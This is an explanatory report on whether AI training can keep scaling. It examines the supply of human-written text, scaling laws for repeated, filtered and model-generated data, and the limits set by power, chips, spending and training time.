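Developers could also train models larger than is compute-optimal for their data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute-optimal scaling. It would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would level off after three to six years. They used the Chinchilla formula, in which the penalty for limited text is the same for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found instead that the penalty grew with model size. If the same is true at the frontier, larger models would make up for less of the missing text than the calculation implies. However, their experiments used at most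 400 million distinct tokens, far fewer than the 300 trillion in the calculation.

### Text and other data outside the estimate

The 300 trillion tokens cover only public text written by people. For private text, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook alone holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, and that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion. The messaging figure is probably too low, because they counted an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens, while their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about seven.

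Adding all of this text would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, again because demand grows so fast. They also doubted that developers could use much of it. The users never agreed to have their writing used for training, much of it is of low quality, and competing companies each own part of it, so no single developer could train on all of it.

Nobody knows how many tokens of text an image or a second of video is worth, so the amount of training data in the world's images and video is uncertain. Henighan and colleagues estimated that an image carries at least as much information as about three tokens of text, but the programs that feed images to models often use hundreds of tokens for each. Villalobos and colleagues used 30 tokens per image and per second of video, which puts the world's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. At three tokens per image,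 the images would come to only 30 trillion. It is also unclear how much training on video teaches a model about reasoning in words.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, gives the most recent broad estimate that includes these sources. It estimates that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens will be available by 2030, enough for training runs between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Data was the most uncertain of the four constraints its researchers examined, and they expected power and chips to run short before data.

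The stock also leaves out records of model use. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion words a year. That is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, but because models wrote it, training on it raises the problems of synthetic data. The messages that users send to the models are human text, and Villalobos and colleagues list them as a possible source without estimating their volume.

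Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying for text makes sense for specialised material but not as a replacement for the web.

### Narrowing access

Developers may not be legally allowed to train on every page that Google can index. Courts have yet to settle how far copyright law allows training on published text without permission. Epoch AI's researchers expected copyright restrictions to have little effect on the total volume of text, because individual bloggers would struggle to prove that a company trained on their work, and large publishers can sell licences. OpenAI had already signed agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. The researchers thought restrictions would have more effect on the supply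 of books and reputable news, which are a small part of the web but among its best-edited text.

Some sources are also producing less new text. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. That number fell below 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The drop hardly affects the total volume of text. Even if every question and its answers ran to 1,000 tokens, the missing 150,000 questions a month would come to less than two billion tokens a year. The drop matters more for subject matter, because old answers go out of date and fewer people are publishing solutions to problems with new software.

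The stock is also very uneven across languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share applied to tokens, the indexed web would hold less than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. Chinese developers can add text in other languages to their datasets, but the small share of Chinese limits how much training text is available on subjects that people discuss mainly in Chinese.

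### "Peak data" and the projection in 2026

Predictions of this shortage have been wrong before. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good training text was roughly half books, papers and other curated writing and half web pages. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could beat curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that models could train on the same text more than once without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Qwen3's training set is more than three times as large as the 2022 estimate of the entire stock.

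In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, said that the field had reached "peak data". TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports a stronger claim by Elon Musk, that AI training had used up "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before he spoke. Taken literally, Musk's claim was wrong, because the largest disclosed dataset at the time was about a thirtieth of the indexed web. Sutskever's claim is more defensible if it means that there is only one internet and that developers had already collected the best and most accessible parts of it. Token counts can't be used to check this because they don't measure quality.

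For a while, OpenAI's models seemed to support him. The company's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A shortage of either text or chips could cause such a pause. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from 2025, attributed it to the time needed to build data centres and to cheaper ways of improving models after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it. From GPT-5.3 on, OpenAI's loss began to fall again, and steeply. The company mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI may also have found new data, but such a fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that a shortage of text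 had already stopped progress in pretraining in 2024.

The period in which the revised projection expects text to run out has begun, but no disclosed training run has come near using the full stock. The largest datasets amount to about an eighth of the 300 trillion effective tokens, though between a fifth and nearly three quarters of the distinct usable text. The scenario in which heavy overtraining exhausted the stock by 2025 did not happen at any developer that publishes its figures. In 2026, Xu and colleagues still described a shortage of data as a condition that pretraining was likely to enter. If datasets grow from Microsoft AI's 30 trillion tokens at the old rate of 2.4 times a year, they will reach 300 trillion in 2029. If they only double each year, as they would if compute grew fourfold annually and the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed constant, they will get there around 2030.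 Both dates are later than the projection's median of 2028 but well within its range, and an undisclosed dataset at OpenAI or Google could bring them forward.

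## Reusing, filtering and generating training data

A developer who has collected all the good text available can train on it several times, loosen the filters that discard most of the web, or have a model generate more. Most of the evidence on how much these methods add to the supply comes from models far smaller than those in use, and the formulas fitted to that evidence make very different predictions for large models.

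### Several passes over the same text

Before 2023, most large language models saw each document once. To measure what a second or a tenth pass is worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. Their law keeps the Chinchilla form but replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number,

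D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. Each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The 2023 runs gave an R* of about 15. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own runs, they got 7.75, so the value depends on how the models are trained. The table gives the effective tokens for both values, as multiples of the distinct text:

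| Passes | Effective tokens, R* = 15 | Effective tokens, R* = 7.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 8.75 |

Four passes over the same text train a model nearly as well as one pass over four times as much text. In the largest direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. Most of the loss is irreducible, and by the corrected Chinchilla formula the difference would be about 3% of the reducible part. That is still small, given that the first model needed only a quarter as much text.

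Under the formula, extra passes over the data can stop helping but never do harm, so it cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Some models trained for 44 passes did get worse midway through, and Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit.

Lovelace and colleagues put the harm in. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their simplest law counts every repeated token as fresh and then adds a penalty,

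P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P is about 0.023 with standard settings. A model with as many parameters as distinct tokens pays 0.07 after four passes and 0.35 after sixteen. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, four passes cost only 0.003. This one-constant penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, while the effective-data formula explained 58%. A version with four constants, in which each extra pass does more damage than the last, explained 99%.

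The new law also changes the recommended model size. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, Chinchilla's law gives 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, and the effective-data law gives 950 million parameters and seven passes. Lovelace and colleagues recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. They trained all three models, which reached perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7 respectively.

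Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite in 2023, putting most of any extra compute into training a smaller model for more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the base formula, whose constants came from DeepMind's runs and fitted the 2023 runs badly even where no text was repeated. With constants refitted to the 2023 runs, the 2023 law also favours larger models. The matter is not fully settled, because Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice directly. With 25 billion distinct tokens and several hundred times as much compute, a model with 27% fewer parameters than Chinchilla's law recommended reached a lower loss.

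It is hard to say which advice a frontier developer should follow, because laws that fit small runs well give very different predictions for large ones. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained for four passes over 10 trillion distinct tokens, the fits of Lovelace and colleagues predict that the three extra passes lower the loss by about 0.006 before any penalty for repetition. The one-constant penalty cancels about half of that gain. The four-constant penalty is 0.09, which would make repetition a serious mistake, but it falls below 0.0001 with the constants fitted under stronger regularisation. This model is 500 times the size of the largest one used in the fits, and Lovelace and colleagues warn that their exponents may not hold at such scales.

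In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) proposed a law with separate terms for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model that is too large for its distinct data. The predicted loss can never exceed that of a model that has learned nothing. They compared their law with five older ones on nine collections of training runs, five of them published by other groups. When they held back the runs with the most compute or the most data and predicted them, their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. If it is right, every dataset has a model size beyond which the best achievable loss gets worse, even with unlimited compute. They point out that each fit holds only for one way of training, and that a different way can change that size a lot.

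### Spending compute instead of text

Because compute grows much faster than the supply of web text, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, the loss stopped improving at 3.75. More passes over the text eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

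Much of the trouble came from too little regularisation, meaning methods that discourage memorising. The standard method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so the model retains only patterns that the text keeps reinforcing. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but the best setting for the largest models in the experiment was 3.2, about thirty times as strong. With this stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Lovelace and colleagues later found that raising weight decay to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%, although it made models slightly worse when no text was repeated.

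Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start and document order, and averaged the scores they gave to each possible next token. The members of such an ensemble learn somewhat different patterns, and averaging reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. They extended fitted curves to unlimited members of unlimited size and estimated a limit of 3.17, which the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

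The baseline recipe already used repeated text, so this gain comes on top of ordinary repetition. But training those five models for about 16 passes each took a total of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. The same multiple for 30 trillion tokens would be 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about thirty times the largest training run that one forecast expects by 2030. Running the result can take much less compute, since a single model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the advantage of an ensemble of eight when trained on the original text plus text the ensemble generated.

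The gain persisted at every dataset size they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens. They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of that gain came from changes to the training recipe, because the single model used an earlier one, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

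Other researchers have looked for data efficiency in diffusion language models, which use much the same network as ordinary language models but learn by filling gaps. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so repeating a passage gives the model a new prediction task. Ni and colleagues, and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), reported that these models overtake ordinary ones when text is scarce and training repeats it many times.

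Xu and colleagues reproduced that result, but the large gap between diffusion and ordinary models disappeared when they used strong weight decay. On 100 million distinct tokens with standard weight decay, a 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for an ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so this doesn't show that the ordinary model was better. The original gap seems to have arisen mostly because the ordinary models were badly regularised.

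Xu and colleagues found a small benefit from hiding tokens when they trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both the intact text and a copy with random gaps. The loss of their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, fell from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate the benefit as equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The most striking test result was a rise from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but it deserves less weight than it might get because the starting score was worse than guessing.

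They also revised the scaling law, building on the quantization model of separately learned skills:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

In this law, unlike in the Chinchilla formula, a text shortage raises the loss by an amount that depends on model size, and ρ sets how sharply the main constraint changes from parameters to text. The law was fitted to runs on up to 300 million tokens and predicted losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with about 0.03 for the Chinchilla and effective-data laws.

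Even so, experiments this small cannot determine the irreducible loss. The new law gives 0.31, while the fits by Kim and colleagues, on text from the same collection, give values between 1.89 and 1.96. For very large models, halving the reducible loss would take 256 times as much distinct text under the new law and about 19 times as much under theirs.

### Which text to keep

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contribution of better datasets from that of better models. They chose a published model recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

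For this comparison, Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would have been a poor measure. A model trained on forum posts predicts forum posts well and textbooks badly, so its loss on any fixed test text partly measures how closely its training data resembles that text. The average score was noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starts to reduce the noise.

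Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, and simply adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. A compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so the gain from better data probably came from choosing better text rather than having more of it.

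Some modern filters use a trained classifier to select pages likely to improve results, and one study found that such filters can raise benchmark scores without improving prediction of high-quality text. The factor of 12.0 may therefore overstate how much more the models learned in general. The factor of 3.7 understates the value of model research, as Patel and Han argue, because many advances kept very large training runs from failing and would hardly show up in small ones. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text.

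Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested that expectation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared training on all of it with training on the subsets kept by five filters. The mildest filter kept half of the sample, and the strictest kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but it gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters once they had trained for long enough.

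Mohri and colleagues found that adding junk text to training data did surprisingly little harm. Larger models performed better when the data included web pages with their words in random order, because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. Strings of random letters hurt small models but did less damage to larger ones. False statements in otherwise normal prose should be more harmful. In a small check of web pages on MMLU exam topics, however, pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

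The result partly reflects the harm from repetition, because long training on 14 million tokens repeats each of them thousands of times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found the same trade-off with milder filtering. Training on the top 1% of documents by quality gave a better model at first than training on the next-best 9%, but after 30 billion training tokens the loss was 2.80 for the top 1% and 2.33 for the next-best 9%.

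Filtering the whole of Common Crawl will remain worthwhile for a long time, because the amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows faster than the amount of text. From samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues projected that training on all 240 trillion tokens would outperform training on the output of a standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for today's largest pretraining runs. Their small samples also contained few of the duplicates that are common on the web. Removing near-copies from the dataset for *InfoLaw* (2026), a scaling law for text of mixed quality, reduced it from 15 trillion tokens of English to 3.7 trillion.

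Small experiments can also mislead developers about the best mixture. Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of excellent text and wants such text to make up a tenth of the training data. A test run on 100 billion tokens would use each excellent token once, but a full run on 10 trillion would use each a hundred times. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that two such runs are not comparable, even though the proportions are the same.

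### Text written by models

A model can produce as much new text as its owner will pay for. But training models on the output of other models can cause model collapse, a progressive loss of quality that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024.

The process starts with sampling. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 10,000 of the phrases in human writing, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. If the model writes 10,000 phrases, there is a 37% chance that this one never appears. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on that output can't learn the phrase, and neither can a third trained only on the second's output. Rare words, facts and styles disappear first, and each generation of models writes slightly more uniform text than the last.

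Errors in the frequencies of common phrases also add up when each generation of models trains only on text from the one before. If the sampling error from one dataset has variance s², the variance after ten generations is roughly 10s². A model's own errors make this worse when they go in the same direction each time, for example if it slightly overuses common words.

Now suppose developers keep the original text and add each new batch to everything they already have. The tenth batch is a tenth of the total, so its sampling error is weighted by one tenth and adds s²/100 to the variance. The total variance is s² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which stays below 1.65s² however many generations follow. The rare phrase also stays in the data, because developers keep the human text that contains it. Keeping the original data stops the errors from compounding, but it doesn't make a model's output more informative.

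Kim and colleagues found that training on a mixture of original and generated text can improve a model as well as avoid collapse. They had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on both the original and generated tokens. This student clearly outperformed its teacher and matched the estimated limit for single models of any size trained on the original text alone. The generated text cannot have contained facts missing from the original. The student probably combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, much as an ensemble does. Earlier results from Gerstgrasser and colleagues also suggested that self-generated text could help in some situations, but their comparisons did not hold data and compute equal.

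Asking a model to rewrite real documents is safer than asking it to invent text freely. The developer gives the model a document and asks for the same content as, say, an encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers. The facts come from the source, so the output can't drift as far. Training a new model on several wordings of the same facts should also help it learn the content rather than the exact sentences. Kim and colleagues list several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which text derived from the original data made pretraining more data-efficient. Xu and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Kim and others in which generating more rewritten text kept lowering the loss on ordinary web pages. This is stronger evidence than a higher benchmark score, because rewritten text could raise that score by teaching the model the style of the questions.

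A rewritten page may contain mistakes that the original did not, and it can hardly add knowledge that neither the original nor the rewriting model had. Text that a program can check for correctness, such as a solved mathematics problem, is a different case and belongs with reinforcement learning. Patel and Han write that the large developers obviously use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test whether it can enlarge a dataset without hurting the model. They consider this question crucial because the main source of pretraining progress would stall if it can't.

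### How far the supply stretches

The gains overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. By the 2023 formula, four passes over the web's 50 to 200 trillion distinct usable tokens would be worth about 190 to 740 trillion tokens, but the estimate of 300 trillion already includes repetition. It also assumes fairly loose filters, so a developer who loosens a strict filter gets closer to the estimate without exceeding it. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of the text with code did not harm performance on language tasks, but this doubles the supply only for a developer who was not already using code.

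Ensembles and strong regularisation could make the supply of training data last longer. If the fivefold gain held at full scale and datasets kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the shortage would be postponed by just under two years. If datasets only doubled each year, the delay would be about two years and four months. Stronger weight decay requires little extra compute, but most of the fivefold gain requires the very large amounts described above.

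These are the largest experiments behind the main claims:

| Source | Largest model | Most distinct tokens | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 178 billion | Four passes nearly match fresh text |
| Mohri and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 billion | Unfiltered text wins with enough compute |
| Kim and colleagues | Five models of 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion | Worth up to 5.17 times the text |
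| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 400 million | Hiding tokens is worth 1.3 times the text |

None of these comes close to frontier scale. The runs on 178 billion tokens used 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP each, less than a six-hundredth of the compute of Microsoft AI's 2026 model. Developers filter, repeat and generate text in much larger runs, but that does not show how much these methods help. Galactica, a scientific model with 120 billion parameters, kept improving through 4.25 passes over its data. Its developers did not train a comparison model on fresh text, so the run shows that repetition can work at that size but not how much worse it is than using new text.

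## Chips, power, money and training time

A developer could run short of electricity, chips or time as well as training text. In its 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI estimated how much of each a single developer could get and how large a training run each would allow. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible.

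### The ceilings for 2030

| Constraint | Assumed for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between sequential steps | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

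A gigawatt (GW) can power around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, and other chips count as H100-equivalents in proportion to their computing power.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With cooling and networking, such a cluster needs 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per unit of energy by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that again, and runs three times as long to spread out the demand. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

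27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW.

Such a run would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. One developer can hardly get more than a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to be about 100 million. In 2024, output was limited by packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and by the production of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers had already sold almost all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. Epoch AI expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. It thought power would limit training first, followed by chips.

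### Power and chips in 2026

By November 2026 the world's largest AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The September ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists it at about 946 MW, close to the bottom of the range for a single campus in 2030. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it would pass 5 GW, the top of the range, in late 2028.

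The electricity grid expands much more slowly. In the US, a new transmission line takes about ten years, a new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Developers have partly avoided these delays by generating their own power. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* describes how the first Colossus used mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch AI expected the cost of powering a training run in 2030 to be about 40% of the cost of its chips. A developer who could afford the chips could also afford power at that price, although pipelines, permits and commitments to cut carbon emissions could still cause delays.

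Chip production has also kept pace. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The 2024 forecast assumed that each new chip would be 44% faster than the chips of a year earlier. With the expected increase in the number of chips, that implied growth by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year, so sales have followed the upper half of the forecast. Every finished chip needs packaging and memory, so the supply of both has expanded enough to sustain this growth. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, about the number of H100s that analysts had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

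Customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. If that stock also grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach about 94 million by late 2027, close to the 100 million that Epoch AI wanted to see by 2030.

Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the Colossus 2 site would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July, 69 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If the whole site ran for 72 days, as Meta's cluster did, and used its chips as efficiently, it would deliver about 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nine months would give about 10²⁸, again the bottom of the 2030 range. Actual training runs there would probably use less, because several companies share the site and much of its work is not training.

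The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site Epoch AI lists for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies a doubling only every ten months. Even at that slower rate, one site would reach the required 20 million in early 2030. Companies may announce larger sites before then, or connect several sites.

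Distant sites could be connected for a very large training run. Epoch AI considered data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Each update of the model requires two circuits of the loop, which would take light about 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run could therefore make about 240 million updates, enough for some 6 × 10³¹ FLOP if each update used 60 million tokens. The links must also carry a great deal of data, but adding fibre costs little compared with the chips.

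### How long spending can keep growing

Much of this growth came from larger budgets. The most expensive computing cluster in June 2022 cost about $200 million, and three years later the first Colossus held over $7 billion of hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months because their owners used more chips and better ones. A cluster for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. To rise from $7 billion in 2025 to $300 billion in 2030, the cost of the most expensive cluster would have to slightly more than double each year.

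Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by these four companies and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks had already doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP.

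AI developers' own spending on computing is rising faster. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's annual bill to about $640 billion, not far below the combined investment of the four technology companies in 2026. Revenue might support that, but only if it grew extraordinarily fast. In August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, its *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

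If spending on training levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chip price-performance, which rises by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, the fourfold growth that developers have been achieving each year would take between four and five years. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar forecast, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Progress that took six years after the release of ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years. The timing is speculative, but it is hard to see how budgets could keep multiplying for another decade. The limit on spending seems to be the strongest part of the resource argument, and it would slow the growth of compute rather than end it.

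OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training in 2026, but they did so for safety and security reasons, not for want of resources.

### Why more chips cannot finish any run on time

Even with unlimited chips, a developer could not complete an arbitrarily large training run in three months. Each training step uses a batch of tokens to update the model's parameters, and the next step cannot start until that update is finished. Within a step, each layer also needs the previous layer's output before it can run.

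Larger batches mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. The adjustment computed from a batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, much as a poll is a noisy estimate of public opinion. A larger batch reduces the noise, and once the estimate is accurate enough, further tokens add little. One approximation is

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + b₀/b),

where b is the number of tokens in the batch and b₀ is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size makes half the maximum progress, and one ten times as large makes 91% of it. The larger batch takes ten times the computation and achieves less than twice as much.

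Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, turned these delays into a bound on the size of a run. They assumed batches of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. Starting a calculation on a chip and passing the result to other chips takes at least 9 microseconds, however small the calculation. With the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the bound for three months follows:

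time per step = 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

steps in three months ≈ 2.2 billion

tokens = 2.2 billion × 4 million ≈ 8.7 × 10¹⁵

parameters = tokens / 20 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁴

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

This is about a hundred times the run that Epoch AI considered feasible for 2030. It would need nearly thirty times the estimated 300 trillion effective tokens of human text, so a developer relying on such text would run out long before reaching this bound. Doubling the length of the run, or halving the delay, would allow four times the compute, because the numbers of parameters and tokens would both double.

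Costs start to rise well before the bound. To train a larger model in the same time, a developer has to divide the work among more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece and spends more time waiting for data. An H100 can multiply and add about 300 pairs of numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, H100s fell below 80% of the efficiency of a single chip once runs exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a tenth of the size projected for 2030, so a run of the projected size would need better connections between chips or would waste some of its hardware. If the fast links inside a server extended across the whole cluster, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

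All these figures depend heavily on how the critical batch size grows. As a model improves, its remaining errors become harder to detect and it takes more text to tell which adjustment would help, so larger batches become useful. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reasoned that the critical size should be inversely proportional to the reducible loss, which makes it grow roughly as compute to the power of 1/6. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported an exponent of 0.33. That value moves the efficiency threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The absolute bound could then be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models were overtrained. But the gap between the two results is too large for the delay bound to support a confident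 prediction that scaling will stop.

### Why developers do not train for years

A developer with too few chips could train for longer. But chips and methods improve in the meantime, so a competitor who starts later can finish first or end up with a better model.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which disputes the model behind this argument, sets out its simplest form. A developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline T, and buys hardware at the start of the run, S. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total compute from the budget is proportional to

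(T − S) × e^(gS).

A training run that starts later can use better chips but has less time to use them before a fixed end date. For a run that starts at S and ends at T, total compute is greatest when T − S = 1/g, where g is the rate at which hardware improves. At g = 0.281 a year, no run should last longer than about three and a half years.

Better training methods shorten this a lot, because a developer who starts later can use those too. The two growth rates add up. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 1.35 times a year and training methods 3 times:

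1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI's newer estimate of the limit on training time ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months because its inputs are uncertain. The original analysis, *The Longest Training Run*, put the limit at under three months for developers who could not upgrade their hardware during a run and under 1.2 years for those who could. Rising budgets would be another reason to wait before starting a run, but the newer estimate leaves them out because developers can now add newly bought chips to a run in progress. They can't so easily replace the model's design halfway through, so the estimate still includes the effect of better methods.

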